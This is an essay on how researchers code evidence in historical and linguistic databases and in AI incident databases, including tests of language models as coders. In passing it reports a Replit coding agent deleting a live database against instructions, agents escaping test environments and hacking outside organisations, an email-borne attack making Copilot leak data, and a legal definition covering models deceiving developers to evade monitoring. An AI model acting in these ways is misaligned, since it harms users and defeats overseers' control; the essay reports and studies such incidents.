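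The new codes also partly match what the critics had argued. In *Big Gods and big science* (2022), a response to commentaries on the companion test, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues report that their experts found at least limited moralising punishment in 18 of the 33 local religions in the sample, and none in nine. Hawai'i is now coded as having some from 1000 CE, more than seven centuries before Europeans arrived. So is Latium from 3600 BCE, which covers all ten observations that the 2019 analysis had counted as absences. The researchers now infer that early Latium lacked a religion whose main concern was morality. Seshat's *Moralizing Supernatural Concern and Punishment*, a set of data tables, gives the reasons beside the code, including evidence from early Roman law and neighbouring cultures.

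In *Coding, causality, and statistical craft*, Purzycki, Bendixen and Lightner (2023) argued that problems at every stage of the companion test, from the coding to the causal inference, made it impossible to test the hypothesis. Benjamin Purzycki had also worked on the 2019 critique. The three objected that Seshat had replaced most of its missing values with "inferred absent" without evidence for doing so. Turchin and colleagues replied that the critics had overlooked 210 pages of narrative and 219 pages of tables justifying the codes. They added that they still used "unknown" where information was lacking, as for the Mande people of the Inland Niger Delta.

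The tables show that the inferences had a basis, contrary to the charge, though some of the reasons are thin. For the Paris Basin, the coders inferred that morality was not the main concern of religion from 3200 to 27 BCE, because it was not the main concern of any known pre-Christian polytheism in Europe. They used two sentences to justify an inference covering more than 3,000 years. This looks rather like the copied codes the historians had objected to, but the coders labelled it as an inference and gave their reason, so a specialist on prehistoric Europe can contest it.

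The two groups also disagreed about whether a regression can reveal causes. Purzycki and colleagues argued that data alone cannot show the direction of causality. Turchin and colleagues replied that dated data can, because a cause cannot come after its effect. But this reasoning works only if the dates are right, and the dispute had been about the dates of beliefs from the start.

### What the open code made possible

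Beheim and colleagues could trace the error to particular lines of code because the authors had put their data and scripts online. They could also change the treatment of the unknowns and rerun the analysis to see how much the result depended on it. If the authors had published only the paper, the critics might have suspected a problem with missing data but could not have shown that it determined the conclusion. The code was also available during peer review, but the error was not caught then. The script for the check on dates was missing, so the critics had to work out from the paper what it did.

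It helped just as much that Seshat's coders had written "unknown" when they did not know. If they had entered "absent" from the beginning, the scripts would have had nothing to convert, and a critic would have had to check the sources for hundreds of observations to discover that no evidence supported them.

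## Should experts, research assistants or language models do the coding?

Databases of cultures and languages have used specialists, trained assistants and, more recently, language models as coders. Each makes different mistakes, and few projects can afford to have specialists code every variable.

### Why Seshat switched to assistants

Seshat's founders gave up on having experts enter all the data because, as Turchin puts it, asking them to fill in hundreds of boxes is "a horrible misuse of their expertise". He estimates that, for many variables, well-trained assistants with a good codebook can accurately enter 80 to 90 per cent of the data from standard texts. The experts can then spend their time on the rest.

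Turchin doesn't cite a test for this figure. Hauser, Kondor and colleagues come closest to one in *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, which used 36,000 of Seshat's data points to test language models. Experts had reviewed 14,000 of these. From past experience, Hauser and colleagues expect expert review to change fewer than 5 per cent of the data.

This is encouraging, but these experts review finished codes instead of coding the cases afresh. The estimate also seems to conflict with the historians' finding that fewer than a third of 60 Seshat codes on Chinese religion and ritual matched the DRH. Both figures could be right, because experts reviewed the topics covered in Seshat's published work, which has mostly dealt with social complexity and warfare. Those topics can be easier for an assistant to code than religion, since it is much easier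 to find out whether an army wore breastplates than what its gods were believed to care about.

Research assistants may not know when a source is unrepresentative, and more training in the codebook would not fix this. The assistant who recorded daily alms rounds in Qing China had used a respectable introduction to Buddhism, but such a book is unlikely to list the places that had no such rounds.

The danger is smaller when less has been written about a society. Research assistants also coded Pulotu, a database of Pacific religions, but its senior researchers came to know the available literature on each society very well, which nobody could do for the Roman Empire.

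Good assistants are also expensive. Seshat stopped using temporary undergraduates because each one took months to train and then left. It now hires people with at least the equivalent of a bachelor's degree, who stay for a year or more. Zsambok (2026), a Seshat researcher, reports in the post *Persuasively Wrong* that collaborators in Hong Kong employed more than 100 assistants for years to build one database from Chinese excavation reports, a scale Seshat could not match.

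A project also has to decide how to divide the work. Researchers who use eHRAF, a large digital collection of ethnographies, often have two assistants code one variable, or a few related ones, across every society in the sample. This improves agreement, and if different people code warfare and religion, neither can easily bend the codes to fit a theory that connects them. A project can instead have one assistant code everything about a society. That person will understand the society better, which helps with high-inference variables, but has to remember hundreds of definitions and may apply some of them differently than colleagues do.

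### What experts add, and why few take part

In the DRH, several specialists can code the same case, and others can confirm an answer in a published entry or add a different one. Disagreements therefore appear in the data, whereas Seshat depends on a research assistant to notice them. The DRH also has separate answers for "Field doesn't know" and "I don't know", so an expert on Shang politics can say they don't know about Shang burial customs without implying that nobody does.

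Overlapping entries can be hard to interpret, as the argument over the Late Shang showed, because experts may have different periods in mind or give no reasons. Editors could require a justification and a confidence rating for each answer, but volunteers facing a long questionnaire might quit. Some experts also have a favourite theory, which can make them less accurate than a well-trained assistant. Having five experts code the same case would dilute the influence of one person's theory, but most cases do not have five experts.

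Coverage is the bigger weakness. The DRH has grown slowly, and its entries cluster in the places and periods that its volunteers study. Historians have little reason to volunteer. Filling in a questionnaire counts for little in hiring and promotion, and most historians have no interest in the theories of cultural evolution that the data will test. Many distrust or openly oppose turning history into numbers, and a small fee won't change their minds.

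The DRH has tried to give historians reasons to contribute. It gives each entry a permanent identifier, so other scholars can cite it like an article, and has sought a listing in a major citation index, which matters for promotion in parts of Asia and Europe. Contributors can also add photographs and long comments, which historians like, though they are of little use to statisticians. Seshat asks for less of experts' time, since checking an assistant's codes is quicker than entering them. It has also made some experts co-authors, which rewards them but gives them an interest in the paper's success.

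Persuasion can work if a project lasts long enough. Charles Muller spent more than a decade trying to get scholars to contribute to the Digital Dictionary of Buddhism, and once enough of them had done so, contributing became normal in the field. Requiring contributions worked faster in genetics, where most journals make authors deposit DNA sequences in GenBank, a public database, but historians face no such requirement.

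### Two databases of grammar

Linguists have used both experts and research assistants to code similar material. For the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS), experts coded features of grammar such as word order. Each expert chose the features they found interesting, and the average language was coded for only 18 per cent of the database's features. Grambank, a newer database, uses trained assistants, and its average was 69 per cent when researchers compared the two. It then covered fewer languages than WALS (1,456 against 2,466), but it has since grown to 2,467.

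The gap matters more than it appears to from the two percentages, because most research questions involve at least two features. A linguist who wants to know whether languages that put the verb last also tend to put "of the house" before "roof" can use only languages coded for both features. If the missing codes were scattered at random, about 3 per cent of WALS languages would have both (0.18 × 0.18), compared with 48 per cent of Grambank's. Missing codes are not random in practice, but the difference would still be large.

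Grambank still relies on experts. New assistants practise by coding a language that somebody has already coded, then go through every feature with a supervisor. Each feature has a "patron", a named specialist who leads discussion of doubtful cases and makes the final decision. Grambank keeps a public record of these discussions, so critics can read the argument behind a code, which they can't do with Seshat because its comments are private.

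The codebook also covers features that a grammar doesn't mention. *LLM Agents as Computational Typologists* (Yang, Hammerly and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the rule for coding whether a language has a definite or specific article, such as "the". A coder enters 0, for "absent", only if the grammar is otherwise comprehensive and has no such article in its text or examples. If the grammar lacks enough analysis to tell, the coder enters "?". Seshat's researchers and their critics argued for years over much the same distinction.

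High coverage doesn't prove that Grambank's codes are more accurate than those in WALS. Grammars are also easier to code than histories, because one book often covers most of the features and its author has usually studied the language firsthand. Still, Grambank's system of assistants with a specialist for each feature looks like the best compromise any of these projects has found, because experts decide the hard cases and the database doesn't have gaps where they lost interest.

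### Testing models on what they remember

Hauser and colleagues tested language models to see how much of Seshat's data they had already learned. The researchers turned the data points into multiple-choice questions, such as whether a given polity had writing in a given period, with four possible answers: "present", "absent", "inferred present" and "inferred absent". In August 2024 they put the questions to seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. They gave the models four worked examples and an instruction to act as a history expert, but no books to consult.

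The correct answer was "present" in 47 per cent of cases, so a model could have scored 47 per cent by always choosing "present". Hauser and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which calculates accuracy separately for each of the four codes and averages the results. On this measure, always choosing "present" scores 25 per cent, the same as guessing.

Scores ranged from 33.6 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B to 46.0 per cent for GPT-4-Turbo. The task was hard partly because models had to predict whether Seshat's evidence was direct or indirect, which depends on the sources the research assistants found as well as on history. But even in a version with only "present" and "absent", where guessing scores 50 per cent, the best score was 63.2. By plain accuracy, the top models got about 53 per cent of the four-choice questions right, six points better than always answering "present", according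 to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page.

GPT-4-Turbo's scores also varied by region and period:

| Societies | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Latin America | 49.2% |
| Europe | 44.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 42.6% |
| Oceania | 38.0% |
| 8000 to 6000 BCE | 55.3% |
| 1500 to 2000 CE | 38.7% |

A lack of training data about Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa may explain their low scores, but it does not explain the whole table, since Europe is not at the top and the best-documented centuries have the worst score. Early societies are probably easier to guess because a Neolithic village had few of the features Seshat covers.

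Hauser and colleagues concluded that the models fell short of experts, but they did not give experts the same test. They graded the models against Seshat's own data, most of which experts had not yet reviewed, so some answers marked wrong may have been right. All seven models are now more than two years old.

*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026), a newer test, compares models with about 20 history professors and doctoral students on questions based on China's imperial examinations. The best models were competitive on historical reasoning but far worse at explaining terms and answering factual questions than historians who could consult reference works. Coders need the same precision with terms and facts, and they can also consult reference works.

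Seshat's researchers also tried to use models' memory to produce new data. They had models list crises, such as assassinations, civil wars and rural uprisings, in 571 polities from the 31st century BCE to the present. Reddish (2026) explains in *The Feverish Library: how (not) to do history with LLMs* that the aim was to use the models and their training data to find the periods when states were falling apart. Holder (2026), a research assistant on the project, describes in *Unravelling Hallucinations* the work people then had to do to check the results.

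### Giving the model the book

A fairer test gives the model the same text as a human coder. Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*, using 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. They asked seven models about 115 features, including whether a ritual was a funeral and whether it involved dancing. One model had only the ritual's name and source, and had to search the web. Harvey Whitehouse, who led the retracted paper on moralising gods, is a co-author of the study.

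Each model's F1 score combines the share of the real features it found with the share of its reported features that were real. A perfect score is 1. The best model scored 0.41, about what a model would score if it found half the real features and two-thirds of its reports were wrong. The best models did fairly well on concrete features such as dancing and singing, scoring above 0.6, but scored below 0.3 on interpretive ones such as psychological discomfort.

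For six further features, all involving people moving or making sounds together, two people had coded each ritual independently. Their average kappa was 0.57, compared with 0.23 between pairs of models. A project that switched models could therefore produce a noticeably different database. The models also tended to report features that were absent, especially in long texts, while human coders tended to miss features that were present. By the study's measure, people missed about half of the features that were present but wrongly reported only 4 per cent of those that were absent.

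The models were at a disadvantage because they received short definitions instead of a detailed codebook with examples, and because for nearly all of the 115 features the answer key was one person's judgement. But better instructions would not remove every difficulty, because the models did worst on the features that people disagreed about.

Yang and colleagues gave models more help. Their program searches a grammar for the relevant sections, reads them, cites the passages it relies on and checks its own conclusion. They ran it on 25 grammars with Grambank's coding instructions and compared the results with Grambank's codes. The best F1 score, weighted by how common each code is, was 70.7 per cent, about eight points higher than the 62.5 scored by always guessing the most common value for each feature. The models they used were fairly small, and the strongest models of 2026 might do better.

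Some of the program's errors resemble those that human assistants make. In the grammar of Ik, a Ugandan language, it coded the past tense as absent because it found no single marker for it, although Grambank does not require a single marker. In another grammar, it searched for "object nouns" and missed the relevant section because the author calls them "object participles".

Most worryingly, when one of the best models failed to enter "?" where Grambank's coders had, it entered "absent" about two-thirds of the time. The same conversion of "?" to "absent" led to the retraction of the *Nature* paper, but a model makes it while reading, so there is no line of computer code for a critic to find.

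Seshat is now trying the open-book approach as well. The Complexity Science Hub's *From Historical Texts to Structured Data* (2026) announces a talk at the Vienna institute, where several Seshat researchers work. It describes models that can take in long documents, find relevant passages, compare them with coding definitions and produce candidate codes linked to the evidence "in minutes". The announcement gives no accuracy figures, but it rightly describes the codes as candidates rather than final codes.

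How much work a model saves depends on the code it assigns. If it codes irrigation as "present" and quotes a page on canals, a person can check that in a minute, but if it codes irrigation as "absent", the checker may have to read the whole book. Since models over-report and people under-report, it would be sensible for an assistant to code first and for a model to then look for passages the assistant missed. The order matters because people who see a model's answer first may be inclined to accept it.

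Asking a model the same question repeatedly is of only limited help. Goodall and colleagues ran some models ten times on each text. Answers given in more than 90 per cent of runs were correct 81 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the least consistent answers. But the features were absent in about 84 per cent of cases, so always answering "absent" would have been correct more often. Researchers would do better to code a random sample by hand and measure the model's errors against it. *A Practitioner's Guide to Using Large Language Models and Generative AI*, aimed at economic historians, explains how to correct for such errors in a regression.

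### Models that have already seen the answers

Open data also makes it harder to test a model as a coder, because newer models may well have trained on the data. Hauser and colleagues kept their questions from leaking to AI companies during the 2024 test, but in January 2025 the Complexity Science Hub published the questions, the answers and many of the research assistants' explanations (*HiST-LLM*, 2025). Seshat also offers its codes as public spreadsheets, and Grambank is public too.

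A language model could "code" a polity by repeating an answer it memorised from Seshat. Suppose a researcher gives it an ethnography of the Hmong and it codes irrigation after 1895 as "absent", which matches Seshat. The model may have drawn this code from the ethnography, or it may have memorised Seshat's code, which rests on one assistant's decision to focus on the A-Hmao. If the model repeated memorised codes, kappa would be high and the assistant's decision would appear to have independent support.

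Some evidence suggests that memory inflates models' scores. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (Hutchinson, 2026) compared five tests of models' historical abilities and found that performance collapsed on data the models were unlikely to have seen. The tests also differed in other ways, such as whether they were multiple-choice, so memory may not explain the whole drop.

Hauser and colleagues suggest using Seshat's data to train models that would help collect more of it, with experts reviewing the results. This might teach a model Seshat's mistakes as well as its conventions. If assistants had often carried a code from one dynasty to the next without new evidence, a model trained on their work could learn to do the same, and its output would look consistent with the existing data.

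Yang and colleagues partly guarded against this by also asking the models for codes without giving them the grammar. A model that does nearly as well without the grammar is probably not getting much from it. A stricter test would use books published after the model's training ended, about societies that no database has coded, and would keep the specialists' codes offline until the test was over. Researchers could also edit a passage to say that the canals were never built, and see whether the model's code changes.

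## How are AI incidents recorded and coded now?

People decide what goes into the AI Incident Database (AIID), while language models make nearly all the decisions for the OECD's monitor. These are the two best-known AI incident databases, and both rely mainly on the news, so they miss many of the same incidents.

### The AI Incident Database

A record in the AI Incident Database (AIID) begins when someone submits a web form with a link to a document, usually a news article but sometimes a legal filing, an academic paper or a social media post. An editor then decides whether the document describes an incident. If it does, the editor either adds it to an existing incident as a further report or creates a new incident with a number, a title and a short description. The record also names the system's developer and deployer, if known, and the people or groups the system allegedly harmed.

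Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents in the database in about May 2026. Contributors had sent in 934 submissions anonymously and another 4,932 under 123 names. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across. A few use keyword alerts, or search foreign news using language models and machine translation.

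Even so, the AI Incident Database's leaderboard credits one person, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, about three-fifths of the total. The website names only one other incident editor, Sean McGregor. Much of the database therefore depends on what one person happens to read, as the Ethnographic Atlas depended on what Murdock read.

The AIID publishes a fair amount of provenance. Each incident links to its reports, a leaderboard lists the people who submitted them, and anyone can view the submissions awaiting a decision. The editors also release dated snapshots of the whole database. An outsider can compare two snapshots to see which fields changed, but not why.

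The AIID hosts several taxonomies, or sets of codes, for harms and their causes, rather than a single codebook. Different groups designed them for different purposes. The taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, covers harm. It separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, and it separates harm that has happened from harm that may still happen. The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy covers what a system was for, how it worked and what technical fault made it fail. GMF coders mark each answer as "known" or "potential", much as Seshat's coders tag a code as confident or inferred.

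The editors host several taxonomies because they expect reasonable people to classify the same incident differently. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* reports that when the database had about 750 incidents, 214 had CSET codes and 188 had GMF codes. A reader therefore can't use CSET's codes to count the physical injury incidents in the whole AIID.

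### The OECD's monitor

The OECD's monitor starts from Event Registry, a news platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". The OECD explains what happens next, though it may have changed some of the models since:

1. A small language model reads a summary of each AI-related event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
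2. The models classify each article about the event separately, and the most common label wins. If two of an incident's three articles look like hazards, the event becomes a hazard.
3. Another model reads three articles from different, highly ranked outlets. It writes a title and a summary, and codes the country, the type and severity of harm, and who was affected.
4. The software finds the ten most similar entries already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

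The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* produces far more records than the AIID's volunteers and editors can. In May 2026 it had 9,218 incidents, more than six times as many as the AIID, and 5,312 hazards. On 5 December 2026 it listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards combined, up from about 18,935 in mid-November, an increase of roughly 30 a day.

Many of the hazards are not events in the ordinary sense. Those from the first days of December include a speech by the head of MI6, Bill Gates's warnings to Congress and Tesla's plans for self-driving cars. One entry combines a Samsung robot, Chinese proposals on emotional attachment to robots, and a Chinese arms company's military robots. The number of hazards recorded partly reflects how often prominent people warn about AI.

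Each entry includes an explanation of its label, also written by a language model. This is more than many Seshat records offer, and it lets readers spot mistakes. In one December entry, a scammer used AI-generated images to ask an 81-year-old man in Taiwan for money, but bank staff and police stepped in before he lost any. The event is labeled an incident, even though the explanation describes the harm as "narrowly averted." The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, so the event should probably be labeled a hazard.

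A model generates the explanation to justify its own label, though, and the explanation doesn't quote a passage that supports the label. The OECD does not verify the articles. A model writes the summary and codes when the entry is created, so a correction that a newspaper prints a month later would probably not change them.

The OECD adopted this method in November 2024. It previously used older machine-learning techniques, and it has been recoding the earlier entries to match the new ones. This makes the series more consistent but changes figures that people may already have quoted, so anyone who analyses the monitor's data should save a copy.

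### Three more databases

The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) works much like the AIID. Its editors select entries by hand from public sources, accept suggestions from the public and make the data free to use. They include controversies as well as incidents, and code each entry by sector, system, risk and harm. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a new collection of AI incidents from multilingual news, puts AIAAIC's size at more than 4,500 reports.

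The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AIID, and its researchers use language models to recode them with two taxonomies. The first covers causes, including whether a person or an AI system was responsible and whether the harm was intentional. The second sorts incidents into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The tracker also includes a severity rating for each harm. Recoding is a reasonable response to the AIID's half-finished taxonomies, but any incident missing from the AIID will also be missing from the tracker. Because the two databases share a source, a rise in deepfake scams in one doesn't independently confirm a rise in the other.

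The newest of the five, the Agent Incident Registry, most resembles a coded historical database. It covers AI agents, systems that act through tools such as email or a computer's command line. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026, *The Agent Incident Registry*) searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and other incident databases, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records.

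Each record in the registry needs a source that the researchers could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event. They listed another 52 leads without such a source separately and left them out of their statistics. Each record has a number that they will never reassign and a confidence label, which is "high" for 457 records and "medium" for 30. They keep a log of which candidates they merged, and they froze the collection on 5 September 2026 so that others can reproduce their figures.

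Kumar and colleagues also avoid the mistake that led to the retraction of the *Nature* paper on moralising gods. If a source does not mention safeguards, they code the safeguards as "unknown", not as absent. They did so for 390 of the 487 records, because the sources do not show how the safeguards performed.

The registry also has some of Seshat's weaknesses. One curator made or settled all the initial codes, and a second person checked them while able to see the curator's answers, so Kumar and colleagues rightly report no agreement scores. Their employer sells security products for AI agents, which gives it an interest in how dangerous agents appear. They plan a correction process independent of the company, but it was not running when they froze the data.

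### What counts as an incident

Two cases from the registry show how much the definitions differ. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a company's live database after people had repeatedly told it not to change anything. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak private data, but nobody documented any harm to a customer. The registry codes the first case as realised harm and the second as a demonstration.

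The table applies five other definitions to the same cases.

| Term | What it covers | Replit deletion | Copilot demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID "incident" | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment | Yes | Probably not |
| OECD "incident" | Direct or indirect harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment | Yes | No, but probably a hazard |
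| AIAAIC "incident" | A sudden public disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that causes or could cause harm | Yes | Unclear |
| EU AI Act "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | Only if the loss was serious enough | No |
| California and New York "critical safety incident" | Certain deaths and injuries, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some kinds of deception by a frontier model | No | No |

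The last definition comes from SB 53, California's law on frontier models, the most advanced AI models. The definition has four parts. Three require harm: death or injury from someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), death or injury from loss of control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

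Under this definition, a model tricking its developer can be a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. The theft of a model's weights counts under the first part only if someone dies or is injured. New York's RAISE Act originally required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, but legislators later replaced this with California's definition.

The AIID has a separate category, "issues", for alleged harms that have "yet to occur or be detected" (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, 2022). Two years after the database's public launch, its editors had a growing backlog of such submissions, which were worth keeping but were not incidents. The paper's examples include an AI "prosecutor" developed in China, a general warning about deepfakes in online dating, and research in which small changes to street signs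 fooled a machine-learning system.

The AIID's "issues" are close to the OECD's "hazards", and its editors plan to align the two categories. They do not yet match because the AIID counts near misses as incidents. For example, it lists as an incident that Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights without hitting anyone.

### One can of bear spray

Even with an agreed definition, coders still have to decide how many incidents there were. In one AIID entry, a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) reproduces two of the news reports. According to one headline, 54 workers were treated and one was in critical condition. According to the other, 24 workers were in hospital. At least two articles therefore cover one event, and a coder could record 24, 54 or 55 people harmed, depending on which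 sentence they use.

If the same model of robot punctured cans in nine more warehouses, the events could count as ten incidents, because ten groups of workers got hurt, or as one, because there was one fault. The AIID's editors introduced the term "variant" for a repeat that has the same causes as a known incident, involves the same system and produces similar harm. An engineer listing different faults could then ignore the nine variants, while a safety inspector measuring how often workers get hurt could count them.

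Repeats are a bigger problem with chatbots because millions of people use the same system. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AIID for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. They also had the model estimate how many harmful conversations each incident represented. The estimates totaled two conversations for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

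By one count the harm grew sixfold, and by the other it grew at least five-thousandfold. The counts differ so much because the 12 incidents in 2025 are of very different kinds. Six concern individual people, three are safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to give harmful answers, and three are composite stories, including one about a statement by OpenAI on its users. The composite stories presumably account for nearly all of the larger total. Mengesha and colleagues are right to store a range of harm for each entry, but a range from ten thousand to more than a hundred thousand is too wide to support much of a trend.

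Some incidents also lack a clear beginning or end. A discriminatory algorithm helped Dutch authorities wrongly accuse families of childcare benefit fraud, and many of their children ended up in foster care. *Lessons for Editors* points out that it is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, or when the harm to the families stopped. Editors could record this as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. Seshat's researchers face a similar choice when they split a long-lived polity into phases, but they have a rule of thumb of three centuries.

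### Linking reports by machine

AIID editors spend a lot of time attaching each report to the right incident, and Russo and colleagues tested whether software could help. They used an October 2024 snapshot of the database, with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, to train several programs to rank the known incidents by similarity to a new report. The best program ranked the right incident among the top three for 98 per cent of the test reports, but for only 77 per cent when it used titles alone.

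Checking three candidates instead of 815 would save an editor a great deal of time. But the test only required the program to find an incident that was already in the database. The program did not have to recognise when a report described a new incident, which an editor must do before adding one. Russo and colleagues had also not yet tried the program in the AIID's daily work.

The OECD's monitor links reports without an editor, and it makes visible mistakes. On 4 December 2026 it had two entries for Bitcoin's fall below $50,000 amid fears that AI would break its cryptography. The duplicates are an accidental test of whether the monitor codes the same event the same way each time. Both are labelled "hazard", but one has codes for economic harm and for the general public as the affected group, while the other has no code for either.

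Events that stay in the news for a long time cause a different kind of duplicate. The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. A fatal crash could therefore appear once when it happens, again when the family sues and a third time when the court rules. Mengesha and colleagues think this has a real effect on the monitor's counts, because articles about an incident often appear months or years afterwards.

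Zhang and colleagues try to avoid both problems in RiskNet. A language model first extracts the main facts from each article, such as who was involved, which AI system was involved, and when and where the incident happened. Articles without enough of these facts go into a separate category for general discussion, which should keep most speeches and trend stories from being counted as incidents. The software then looks for up to 150 similar articles by comparing full texts, and up to 150 more by comparing only the extracted facts. A second model judges whether each pair describes the same incident, and the software groups the matches cautiously. Comparing the facts separately makes sense because articles about different crashes can use similar words.

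### What companies have to report

Companies know more about their own failures than journalists do, and some laws now require them to report the worst ones. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies to tell national authorities about serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems, a legal category for uses that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. They have two days to report an incident if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, ten days if someone dies, and 15 days otherwise.

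These deadlines probably do not bind anyone as of December 2026. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the Act's duties for those systems have been postponed. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission. The postponement does not appear to affect this duty.

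California's SB 53, which is already in force, requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws apply to only a handful of companies. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, no jurisdiction outside the EU, California and New York required companies to report AI incidents as such.

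Official reports could contain much of what news stories leave out. The European Commission's draft template for high-risk AI systems has fields for the product's serial or batch number and its software version. The first report gives a likely cause, and the definitive cause follows in a final report. This is sensible while facts are still coming out, and an incident database could do the same by dating each version of a coded value.

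Companies do not always know what has gone wrong. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38 per cent of the incidents. Some harms are visible only to the people who suffer them. If a hiring tool unfairly rejects someone, the company that made it may have no record of a failure.

The public will see little of what companies do report. Reports under the two articles of the EU Act go to different authorities, and nobody is required to combine or publish them. The laws in California and New York do not require publication either. In early December 2026 the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, after both companies reported that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations. The OECD has an entry on this because newspapers covered it. An outsider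 checking the entry can read the articles but not whatever the companies sent to regulators.

### What the news leaves out

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harmful event and an entry in a public database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that an AI system was involved, make a record that survives, and pass it to somebody who reports it. The database then has to collect the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

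Differences in the share of incidents that get through each step compound. Suppose that 80 per cent of one kind of incident gets through each of six steps, and 50 per cent of another kind. About 26 per cent of the first kind will end up in the database, compared with less than 2 per cent of the second. An analyst who looked only at the database would think the first kind was about 17 times as common, even if the two were equally common.

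Databases built from the news contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow, widespread harms. Mengesha and colleagues contrast a shocking answer from an American chatbot with a credit-scoring model that unfairly penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. The chatbot's answer is likely to be recorded because it is obviously the work of an AI system, it spreads on social media and the company may well apologise. In the credit-scoring case, each applicant sees only a rejection, nobody can afford to sue, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having noticed the pattern.

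The causes of recorded AI incidents are often missing. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need to explain why an agent failed, including a log of its actions, its written reasoning, the instructions its developer gave it, and the tools it could use. Companies hold most of this material and rarely publish it. All 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry list the agent's level of access to its tools as "unknown".

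A few sources can also dominate a database. Kumar and colleagues found realised harm in 24 per cent of the 336 records in their registry in which a generative AI agent took the action itself. But 75 of these records have one independent research site as their first source, and none of the 75 involved realised harm. Without that site the share rises to 31 per cent, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40 per cent. Kumar and colleagues stress that none of these figures is an estimate of how often agents cause harm. Mature security programmes also make a company's products more visible in the registry, so a careful company may appear to have a worse record than a careless one.

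### What news-based records are good for

The AIID's founders hoped that engineers would learn from its incidents the way pilots and aircraft makers learn from crash investigations. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) accept in *From Incidents to Insights* that this has largely not happened, because news stories contain too little technical detail. Aviation databases can draw on investigators with access to the wreckage. The AIID has tried to get companies to explain what went wrong, but only 48 of its 962 incidents had an official response when Richards and colleagues examined them in March 2025.

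Richards and colleagues argue that the database is useful for studying what happens after an incident, since journalists do record who complained, who apologised and who called for a new law. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and deployed the system drew little or no formal response, even though it was clear who was responsible. The greatest demand for legislation followed incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of them deepfakes. Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that organisations got fuller responses than individual users did, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post.

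With only 48 responses, these patterns could easily change as the database grows. The approach is still sound, because it relies on information that news stories record fairly well. The same is true of the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), which sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. These shares are useful, but they don't measure how much of the harm each theme accounts for.

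News-based counts can also provide a minimum. Mengesha and colleagues argue that so much harm goes unreported that even a database with some duplicates will usually contain fewer incidents than occurred. This is probably true of chatbot conversations about self-harm or of unfair credit scores. The argument is weaker for rare events that always make the news, such as a fall in Bitcoin's price, because a duplicate then pushes the count above the true number. The count is also only a minimum if the reports are true, and the AIID includes unproven allegations.

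To get from a count to a trend, Mengesha and colleagues estimate how much harm occurred in each period and how many people or conversations were exposed to it. If harmful conversations triple while use of chatbots doubles, harm per conversation has risen by half. They call a risk "escalating" if harm per use is rising and exposure is not falling, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per use is not. Mengesha and colleagues leave a risk unclassified if experts cannot estimate either quantity to within a factor of 100. This is equivalent to Seshat's "unknown", and it is better than publishing an unreliable trend.

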